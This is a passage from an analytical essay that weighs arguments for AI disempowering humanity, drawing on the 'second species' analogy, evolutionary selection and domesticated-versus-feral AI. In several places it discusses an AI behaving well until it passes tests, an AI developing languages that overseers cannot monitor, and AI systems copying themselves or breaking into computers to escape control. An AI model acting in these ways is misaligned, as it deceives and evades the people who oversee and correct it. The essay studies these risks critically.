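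Permanence is the most severe grade and the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe it while it is happening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of restoring it, though people may survive and even prosper. Delegation to AI does not meet this definition as long as people keep working decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. One can check for these without predicting the future, but people can also lose them suddenly. Chin and colleagues recall that the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five.

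However, a loss of influence should not have to be permanent to count as eclipse. One that ended after a hundred years would still cover the whole life of nearly everyone born into it.

| | Who sets the goals | Whose refusal stops a decision | Who could reverse it | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch with an able civil service | The monarch in outline, officials in detail | The monarch's, and often the officials' | The monarch, slowly | No |
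| Driver following GPS | The driver | The driver's | The driver, at the next junction | No |
| Board that always approves its AI's proposal | The board on paper, perhaps the AI in practice | The board's, if its members read the proposals | The board, if it can still find people to do the work | Probably not |
| State whose defence runs on AI | The government, perhaps on the AI's advice | During an attack, perhaps nobody's | The government, at the risk of defeat | Possibly |

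In May 1918, in a passage translated into Polish in *Panowanie urzędników a przywództwo polityczne* (1997), the sociologist Max Weber wrote that real rule in a modern state lies in daily administration, and therefore inevitably with officials, rather than in parliamentary speeches or monarchs' pronouncements. According to *Max Weber*, a text on his theory of bureaucracy, the people who invented the word "bureaucracy" wanted to suggest that the servant was trying to become the master. A monarch can dismiss any official but hardly all of them at once, since nobody else knows how to collect the taxes. Because officials retire and die and their successors need training, each new monarch has some chance to change the service, but an AI civil service might never retire. Human officials also don't eclipse humanity, however much influence they gain, because people still hold that influence.

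The driver passes every test easily, since GPS chooses only the route. But the driver's ability to navigate without it may fade. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. If navigation skills fade in the same way, a driver who could once have managed without GPS may later be unable to. The test results also depend on how many drivers use GPS. If most of a city follows the same app, the app determines which streets fill with traffic, and one driver's refusal to use it doesn't change that, though the city government could still intervene.

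The board has approved every proposal, but its members may be reading them all and agreeing, or reading none. Suppose one proposal in twenty has a flaw that would lead a careful reader to reject it. The chance that 100 proposals in a row contain no such flaw is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a board that has approved all 100 is almost certainly not reading carefully. If the AI makes such mistakes only once in ten thousand proposals, the same record is almost no evidence either way. The shareholders could find out by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed proposal and seeing whether the board rejects it.

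A company can stop relying on AI as long as people can still do the work. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Service then got worse, particularly in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. It could do this because many people still knew how to do the job. If every company in an industry had relied on AI for twenty years, a board that wanted people to make its decisions again might find nobody to hire.

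The state comes closest to eclipse. An officer who has two minutes before a missile lands can't check the system's recommendation, so the right to refuse it gives the officer little control. In peacetime the government could return to human command, but it would risk losing the next war if its rivals kept their AI systems. If it also relies on AI to advise it on whether to go to war, it may no longer be setting the goals either. All of this could happen without the AI wanting power or resisting being switched off. The obstacle is the risk of returning to human command alone, which the states could remove by agreeing to return together. The change is not permanent while they can still negotiate and enforce such an agreement.

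## The argument from other species: does greater intelligence bring power?

A gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet people decide whether gorillas keep their forests. Many writers fear that people will come to depend on AI in the same way. Butler reasoned like this in 1863 with his horse and dog, and it is still the shortest route from eclipse in ability to eclipse in influence. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out the steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. Slightly rearranged, they are:

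1. People dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI will surpass people in those abilities.
3. So people will lose control over their future.

Grace, Young and Hart add that the future would then lose most of its value. This needs a separate argument, since whatever took control might run things well. Even without that claim, the rest of the reasoning isn't a proof, because the first premise explains only a single case but the conclusion depends on a general rule that whoever has superior cognition ends up in control.

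### Russell, Bostrom, Ngo and Carlsmith

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in Butterick's *Domination*, Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Even mountain gorillas, whose numbers have grown from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000, recovered only because governments and conservationists chose to protect them.

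Turing had relied on the idea that people could turn off a machine's power, and Bostrom answered it with a comparison to chimpanzees. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never flicked humanity's off switch, which he illustrated by miming choking. He answered that people are "an intelligent adversary" who anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. The comparison is a little unfair, because chimpanzees never understood that humanity was a threat, while engineers know where a data centre gets its electricity. Bostrom also gave a reply that doesn't rely on intelligence, which is that people may depend on a system too heavily to turn it off, as they do on the internet.

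Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the "second species" argument its name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He found the short version too vague and replaced it with four claims: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future as a result. Ngo argues only that this has a significant chance of happening if people make no concerted effort to prevent it. Greater intelligence is just one of his premises, so on his account it is not enough by itself to give AI control.

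Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk but also "very far from airtight logic". He sometimes puts it as a warning that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He starts from the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species "more powerful than humans", so he assumes the power that the argument is supposed to derive from intelligence.

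### Elephants, Neanderthals and rats

Among animals in general, intelligence doesn't seem to bring dominance. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. One possible reply is that intelligence brings dominance only above a threshold that elephants never reached. The economist Edoardo Campanella, writing in the Taipei Times, attributes this idea to Russell, who thinks humans crossed a threshold beyond which no other primate could compete with them.

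A threshold would explain the elephants, but it weakens the inference to AI, because people are already past it. Neanderthals and modern humans may be the closest natural case of two species that were both past it. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and small numbers each contributed, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Their disappearance is therefore not a clear example of a more intelligent species displacing a less intelligent one.

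Human dominance is also incomplete. People have wiped out many large animals, but after centuries of trying they have not got rid of rats, and mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year. Rats breed quickly and eat almost anything, while gorillas breed slowly and need a lot of forest. So dominance depends partly on how vulnerable the weaker species is. People are more like gorillas than rats, since they breed slowly and need farms, clean water and electricity.

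### Brains or inherited knowledge

In his talk, Bostrom says technology is the immediate cause of human success and the human mind is the ultimate cause. He compares Kanzi, an ape who learned about 200 words, with the physicist Ed Witten. He says their brains are basically the same, so a few fairly minor changes must account for the advance from broken-off branches to ballistic missiles. If so, another change of that size could have enormous consequences.

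Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that people owe their success to sharing information in communities over generations. They reject the view that raw brainpower explains it, which they call the "Great Brain" theory. Bostrom's own figures give their argument some support. If Earth were a year old, he says, the human species would be ten minutes old and industry two seconds old. By those figures, people had no industry for 99.7% of their history, although their brains were much the same for most of it.

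Some of the evidence comes from comparing apes with children. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), an overview of Henrich's book on the subject, describes 15 tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Two-year-olds are still developing, so the tests don't rule out that adults also have a large advantage in solving problems alone.

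Inherited knowledge can even be better than the understanding of the people who use it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Extensive soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who copied the traditional recipe without understanding it would avoid this harm, while a clever cook who shortened it as much as possible without making the root taste bitter would slowly poison the family.

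AI models benefit from inherited knowledge too. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) uses 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. One model reached the goal in 0.6% of its attempts without help. The same model, no more capable than before, reached it in 95.8% after reading a note of at most 300 characters that stated the rules.

All this changes the first premise more than it refutes it. A chimpanzee would gain nothing from access to a library, because using inherited knowledge takes a brain that can learn from others. Henrich and Muthukrishna themselves think that human brains grew by 56 billion neurons over about two million years mainly for that purpose. People therefore owe their dominance to a cognitive difference, but turning that difference into power took large populations and a very long time.

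### Whether AI can build up knowledge of its own

If humans became powerful by accumulating knowledge, an AI smarter than any individual might still be weak against eight billion people with libraries and universities. But AI systems can accumulate knowledge too, perhaps faster. Developers train them on much of what humans already know, and can copy what one system learns to a million others.

Several experiments support this reply. In *Language and Experience* (2025), artificial agents played unfamiliar games for two lives each and left advice for their successors, and later generations did better than the first. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong language models developed new languages and passed some of them on to weaker models that could not have invented them. *TerraLingua* (2026) had more mixed results. Populations of AI agents built institutions and reused each other's work when environmental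 pressure, cognitive limits, and shared documents or tools reinforced one another. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing, and greater intelligence alone did not prevent this.

Liu measured how much knowledge AI agents lose when they pass it on. In one condition, a single agent played a world for eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each passed a 300-character note to the next. The chain learned only about as much as the single agent had learned in four lives. In an earlier experiment with different games, chains of people had improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, so AI agents may be worse than people at leaving useful notes. But the loss disappeared when each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. An AI agent can sometimes quickly take in nearly all of a predecessor's experience,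 which a human apprentice can't do.

In Henrich and Muthukrishna's theory, large, well-connected populations innovate faster, but they also need members who think differently from one another, and too much connection can make everyone settle on whichever solution spread first. For example, more than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but they largely vanished for a century after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908. A million copies of one AI model would be well connected but not very diverse, so they might invent less than a million different minds would.

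Unlike chimpanzees, which can't read human science, people can also use much of what AI discovers. Mathematicians improved on OpenAI's refutation of the Erdős conjecture within weeks, and in *Language and Experience* the artificial agents' advice helped human players. This advantage will last only as long as people can follow the results. *GlossoGen* raises the possibility that AI agents will develop languages that people can't monitor, which would put people in a position more like the chimpanzees'.

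### Which abilities bring power

The second premise is already true of many tasks, but not all of them matter for power. AI Impacts notes that a calculator is better than anyone at sums but doesn't dominate people. Ngo addresses this by limiting the claim to "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control", such as coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology. Persuading people, raising money and sticking to a plan for years despite sabotage by opponents presumably count too. Campanella emphasises language, because people build their laws and cultures out of symbols and stories.

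By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence than it first appears. AI's failures on long office projects matter more. It overlooks details scattered across thousands of messages, and anyone trying to gain or keep power has to deal with scattered information. But AI is already good with language, and Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents.

An AI wouldn't have to surpass people in every ability on such a list, because some abilities can stand in for others. An unpersuasive person with enough money, for example, can hire a persuasive spokesman. Other gaps are harder to fill. An AI that can't repair a power station needs people or robots who can, and people can refuse to do the work as long as the AI depends on them for it.

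Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and typographer, doubts that we should focus on intelligence. A gorilla ten million years ago, asked to describe a future human in gorilla terms, would have got the most consequential things wrong. Butterick thinks people make a similar mistake when they imagine AGI as a superior human mind. He prefers to define AGI as any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans, and expects it to be "brutally stupid", something like an advertising network that has learned to steer people. Under his definition, any AGI can dominate people, but that gives no reason to expect that anything will meet the definition. Still, he is right that a thing can gain power over people without outthinking them. This is compatible with the second species argument, which claims only that superior intelligence is enough for control.

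### The drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts that machines will one day match people in every domain but denies that this will cause people to lose control. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. People associate intelligence with dominance, they wrote, because it helped our primate ancestors climb the social ladder. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but have no clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates, which suggests that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason why they would have a survival instinct, though competition between AI systems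 might later select for one.

When LeCun repeated the argument in an interview, the journalist Billy Perrigo replied that the people who have the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. This is a reasonable worry if there are many AI systems, even if very few have that urge. If 500 independently designed systems each had a 1% chance of acquiring it, at least one almost certainly would. However, that system would have to contend with the other systems as well as with people.

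A more serious problem for LeCun is that people could dominate gorillas without having any urge to. A farmer who clears a forest for a field takes land that gorillas need, and they can't stop him. An AI could harm people in the same way while pursuing an unrelated goal, and it might seek power because power helps with most goals. This could happen even though LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to rule.

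### Bosses and babies

LeCun's other argument is that clever people often work for less clever ones. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI will work for a long time like a staff of research assistants. Even if the assistants are better at research than the scientists who use them, "we will still be their boss". He compares this to a doctoral student working under an adviser, except that the student is eventually supposed to become independent.

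A firm doesn't rely on its employees' goodwill alone, however. They need their pay, the law can punish them for stealing from the firm, and colleagues of similar ability can notice misconduct or replace them. An AI doesn't need a salary and can't be imprisoned. Other AI systems could watch it, but copies of the same model may overlook the same things. Developers do have some powers that no employer has. They can test an AI thousands of times before giving it a job, inspect part of what happens inside it, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. The comparison with staff therefore shows that people can direct more able subordinates when they have some means of controlling them, not that AI will obey. Developers would need different means of controlling AI.

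Good management may also weaken people's control. LeCun advises research managers who want breakthroughs to hire the best people, give them "a very long leash" and get out of their way. If people managed very capable AI this way, they would keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority but lose much of what they call real authority.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks the employer is the wrong model. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI. Bosses with cleverer staff are another example, so "only" is too strong, but the gap in ability between a boss and an employee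 is tiny compared with the one Hinton has in mind.

Even if Hinton's plan worked, people would be well looked after but wouldn't have much influence. A baby can get milk by crying, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. In terms of the earlier tests for eclipse in influence, the mother sets nearly all the goals and the baby can't reverse the arrangement, though most babies outgrow it.

In TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun calls Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, which is to build AI that can act only towards objectives people give it, within guardrails. Both men therefore expect safety to come from what engineers put into the system. If engineers can do this reliably, people need not lose control to a more intelligent AI. The gorilla analogy can't show whether engineers will succeed, because gorillas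 never had the chance to shape humans in this way.

### Leaders, fortunes and conquests

Zador and LeCun write that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Studies of leadership broadly support this, though intelligence does help. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the tests that Swedish men took at military enlistment and found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, so roughly one man in six scored at least as high. Zagorsky (2007) found that Americans with higher IQ scores earned more but were not clearly wealthier after he adjusted for other differences.

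These studies compare people with other people, whose abilities differ fairly little. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball player is best, but any professional team would easily beat a team of six-year-olds. So the weak correlations are weak evidence about what would happen with a far larger gap. They do show that property and law can let people who are not especially clever keep power, such as an heir who owns a firm full of engineers. Those arrangements hold because courts and police enforce them and most people accept them.

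Conquests are evidence of what happens when such arrangements break down. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he had overthrown the Aztec Empire, which had millions of subjects. His men had steel, horses, guns and ships, but there is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the Aztecs. In 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the capital and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting on his side.

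In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treated Cortés as a precedent for AI takeover, because a small group with a modest lead in technology and strategy had beaten a far larger society. The comparison seems partly right, since an AI that wanted power could also look for human allies who hated its opponents, and it wouldn't need to be smarter than humanity as a whole. But Cortés is a famous success, and similar expeditions failed. The Maya defeated a Spanish force in 1517, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Cortés's victory also owed a great deal to luck with disease and to divisions among the people he attacked, so it is better evidence for the value of allies than of intelligence.

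### Gorillas did not train people

The ancestors of gorillas had no say in what humans would become, whereas people design, train and own AI systems. They can decide what to reward, delay a release or refuse to build a system at all, and they can discuss the danger years ahead. But Campanella observes that a machine would outsmart people "not by accident, but by design". Although designers can make a system safer, they are also trying to make it more capable, and companies are giving AI systems access to their computers and accounts. Gorillas never gave humans comparable access, and because human evolution took millions of years, no generation of gorillas faced a sudden change.

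Owning and training subordinates hasn't always been enough to control them. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys from the steppe, trained them as soldiers and relied on them for defence. In 1250 a group of these slave soldiers, known as Mamluks, murdered the new sultan and took power, and Mamluks ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. They belonged to the same species as their owners, but they had the weapons, and the sultans had no other force that could stop them. AI systems differ from the Mamluks in many ways, most obviously because the Mamluks already had human desires before they were trained, but the case still shows that makers and owners don't automatically stay in charge.

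Ngo concedes that human evolution and AI development are not fully analogous, but defends the comparison because humans are the best available example of general intelligence. One example is enough to show that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one without a war and without anyone intending it. It isn't enough to estimate how likely that is, especially while researchers still dispute how much of humanity's power comes from individual brains. The argument is a good reason to ask what AI systems will aim at and who could stop them, but answering those questions requires evidence about AI.

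## The argument from evolution: selection, competition and predation

People design AI systems, but they may not determine what goals those systems end up with. If some systems are copied more than others, after enough rounds of copying most systems will have the traits that helped their predecessors spread, even if nobody wanted those traits. Butler sketched this argument in 1863. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and economists have worked it out in enough detail to tell which of its assumptions matter.

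### Predators, competitors, parasites and partners

A species can harm another without hunting it. Ecologists sort the relations between species by what each does to the other:

| Relation | Effect | Among living things | Between AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predation | One kills and consumes the other | Lions and zebras | An AI that uses people as raw material |
| Competition | Each leaves less for the other | Trees that shade one another | Data centres and households that need the same electricity |
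| Parasitism | One lives at the expense of a host | Tapeworms and dogs | A chatbot that spreads by making its users dependent |
| Mutual benefit | Both gain | Clownfish and anemones | A program that gets more computing power because it helps its users |

The serious literature almost never discusses predation, since AI runs on electricity and people are a poor source of it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells the closest example, a fable by Bostrom in which a superintelligence has to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. People would supply little of the material, since all eight billion weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the steel the world makes in a year. Most would die through competition, because the AI had taken the land, water and energy they live on.

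AI systems could compete with people without being hostile to them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that both draw on the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. This assumes that nothing else stops the growth first. Bacteria copy themselves very efficiently, but food shortages and predators limit their growth.

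Harm doesn't require much intelligence either. The Centre gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. Heylighen's main argument is that living things strive to survive because natural selection eliminated those that didn't, whereas language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive to compete. That fairly describes a chatbot that only responds to questions, but rabies is a problem for his argument because a virus spreads without having motives.

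Some biologists expect humans and AI to benefit each other. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could become partners that evolve as a unit if children inherited copies of their parents' AI along with their genes. An AI that harmed its family would then have fewer children to inherit it. Selection against such harm would be weaker if the AI could also move to other hosts, because its spread would depend less on any one family's health. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a possible future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information, but it also warns that AI evolving independently could become uncontrollable.

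Most of the literature argues from competition, but it describes two kinds. In the first, AI competes with people for land and energy. In the second, AI systems compete with one another for customers and computing power, and the traits that help them win also harm people.

### Moravec's marsupials

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1999 book *Robot* that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." His example was South America, which was once cut off from North America and full of marsupials. When the isthmus of Panama rose, he wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought robots in a completely free market would do the same to people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could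 no longer afford to live.

Palaeontologists now describe a slower and more complicated exchange of species. It took millions of years, and most of South America's native plant-eaters were not marsupials. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) analysed about 20,000 fossil finds in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange*. The southern natives went extinct more often than the northern mammals, which supports Moravec's account of which side lost, but the northern mammals did not spread or form new species at a higher rate.

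It is less clear that South America's native mammals lost to superior competitors. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2013) found that the continent's large pouched predators had declined before most of their North American counterparts arrived. Toxodon, a native plant-eater as heavy as a rhinoceros, lived alongside northern species until about 12,000 years ago and died out only after people arrived. About a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, one of them as far north as Canada.

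"Almost never" is therefore too strong, though species do sometimes lose this way. Grey squirrels have replaced red ones across most of England, helped by a virus that kills red squirrels and barely affects grey ones. Moravec's economic argument depends on a completely free market, not on the marsupials, but he expected people to pass laws to keep the robot industries cooperative.

### Variation, fitness and heredity

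The second contest needs an exact definition of natural selection. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions that together are enough for it:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another.
2. **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others.
3. **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

None of the conditions requires genes or living cells. Companies sell different AI models, customers drop some and adopt others, and developers build the next models from the code, data and methods of the successful ones. Fitness here means how many copies or successors a system leaves compared with its rivals.

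In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI development meets all three conditions and that the outcome will be bad for people. He expects companies and armies that let AI make more of their decisions to beat those that don't, which will lead them to adopt whichever agents are most effective. He predicts that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine*, 2025). On his account, this can happen even if no executive or general wants it, because those who hold back will lose to rivals who don't.

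Hendrycks acknowledges that evolution has also produced kindness. Animals help their relatives, who share their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. He doubts that either reason would protect people from AI that is better than them at everything, because people would not be its relatives and would have little to offer it. AI could also evolve very quickly, because a program can copy itself much faster than any organism can reproduce.

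### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too. Puppies differ, breeders let some dogs have more litters than others, and puppies take after their parents. Many breeds nevertheless became gentle and obedient, because dogs that bit people left few descendants. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning covers any process that satisfies the three conditions, including breeding, while the narrow one covers only processes in which nobody chooses. AI fits the broad meaning, but selfish creatures tend to come from selection in the narrow sense.

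Breeders can select for docility directly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in which he bred only the tamest silver foxes. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran it, reported in 1999 that 18% of the pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth sought human contact, whimpering for attention and licking people as dogs do.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. By analogy, an AI is domesticated if people control how it is copied and what succeeds it, and feral if it copies itself without that control. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release as GPT-5. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild with variants of itself.

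AI counts as domesticated if people do the selecting, whatever traits they select for, so domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and AI that an army selected for killing would be domesticated for as long as the army controlled the copying.

A small bias in selection can turn a rare type of AI system into the majority. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are selfish, and that each leaves 10% more copies per generation than other systems do. The ratio of selfish systems to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The two groups are equal in size when 1.1ᵗ = 99, which gives t = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2, so selfish systems become the majority in the 49th generation.

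Now suppose that buyers recognise and discard 15% of the selfish copies each generation. The selfish type's relative fitness falls to 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935, so it shrinks by 6.5% a generation relative to the others. In a population of 10,000 systems, the number of selfish ones would fall from 100 to less than one after 69 generations.

| What buyers discard each generation | Relative fitness of the selfish type | Result |
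|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | Half the population in 49 generations |
| 15% of selfish copies | 0.935 | Dies out |
| 7.5% of selfish copies | 1.0175 | Half the population in 265 generations |
| 15% of all copies | 1.1 | Half the population in 49 generations |

The selfish type declines only if buyers discard more than about 9.1% of its copies, the point at which 1.1 times the surviving share equals 1. In the last row, buyers are as strict as in the second row but can't tell the types apart, so their strictness has no effect. The speed of the trend also depends on the length of a generation. If developers release two generations a year, 49 generations take more than 24 years, which gives people time to notice the trend. Feral programs that copied themselves daily would go through 49 generations in seven weeks.

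### Whether buyers breed for safety

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as hopeful precedents. Both became safer even though companies and states competed fiercely over them. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt it.

The comparison with aviation is weaker when an AI system harms people other than its buyer. Passengers who choose a careless airline risk their own lives, but a company whose AI agent lies to suppliers may profit from the lies while the suppliers bear the losses. Buyers discard systems that harm them but may keep systems that harm others. Regulation and liability law can correct this, as they partly did for aircraft. Boudry and Friederich concede that this is harder for AI, which has far more uses than a reactor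 and so can go wrong in more ways.

They also concede that engineers don't understand AI systems as well as they understand aircraft, but reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeders had accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out poisonous, but their ignorance did not make their crops selfish.

Unlike a fox, though, an AI might work out what the experimenters are testing for. A selfish AI that understood the test could behave well until it had passed. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. They add that selection could build up selfishness only if it grew over many generations without designers noticing and countering it. They are right that deception doesn't explain where selfishness comes from. But training or chance could supply the first 1%,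 as in the table, and deception would then lower the share of selfish AIs that buyers catch. A fall from 15% to 7.5% is enough for the selfish type to spread instead of dying out.

### Breeders, ecosystems and Tierra

In April 2026 the argument reached PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warn that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI.

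Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs copied themselves and evolved. Copying errors introduced variation, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for rapid self-replication. Ray's first program had 80 instructions, and shorter ones soon spread because they took less time to copy. Parasites of about 45 instructions appeared next. They had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites or became immune to them, and that cooperative programs eventually appeared.

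Ray wrote none of these strategies. Parasites also appear in other systems of this kind. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes a system that started with a hand-designed program that copied others, and short parasites arose almost immediately. This is good evidence that unsupervised copying leads to exploitation even among programs with no intelligence. It is weaker evidence about whether programs would exploit people, who were not part of Tierra's world and could switch it off at any time.

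*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot become humanity's successors through evolution unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. This condition seems too strict, since viruses evolve very quickly even though they cannot copy themselves without a host's cells. AI could similarly evolve against people's interests while still relying on their chips and power stations, if people weren't choosing which versions to copy.

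Müller and colleagues think that even the breeder scenario is dangerous, for two reasons that the HUN-REN Centre sets out. The first is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape the control. For example, bacteria that survive an antibiotic pass their resistance on to their descendants. The second is that breeders of AI select for intelligence. Unlike higher milk yield in a cow, greater intelligence in an AI probably also improves its ability to deceive its keepers.

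I think the second reason is the best reply to the comparison with dogs. Thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control partly because the traits farmers wanted, such as wool and docility, didn't help animals escape. AI developers want planning, persuasion and skill with computers, all of which would help an AI escape. They can also select for obedience, but they have to make it improve as quickly as those abilities.

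### Boudry's objection and the reply

Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS titled *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought the paper overstated "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime". The two sides also disagree about how far breeders can be trusted.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stand by their worry about breeders, arguing that developers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, and that tests of behaviour tend to miss rare disasters. The arithmetic supports them. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding no such failure, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand.

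They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. The break-in by OpenAI's agents later that month makes escape even more plausible. But a feral population would have to keep finding computers powerful enough to run on, and pass on useful changes for many generations, while the owners of those computers tried to remove it. This would be easier for a small model that runs on ordinary machines than for one that needs a rack of expensive chips, because the owner of the chips would notice the bill.

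Müller and colleagues put the precautionary principle ahead of all these specific points. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage, and infer that people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The declaration doesn't go that far, because it covers only measures that are worth their cost. It supports cheap precautions, such as monitoring for programs that copy themselves, much better than the "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction that the HUN-REN Centre says the scientists recommend.

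Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until someone specifies how to measure it. They propose that risk assessments cover the whole system around a model, including whether it has become able to evolve.

### Harris's model of deception

The economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk in 2023 that people had seriously discussed the existential risk from AI for about twenty years without producing a single model of it. Climate change and epidemics, he said, had many models that critics could inspect and test against data. He was exaggerating a little, since *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2020 model of competition between AI developers under safety regulation. But his complaint was reasonable, because words like "favour"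 and "tend" don't specify how large an advantage a trait needs or what could cancel it.

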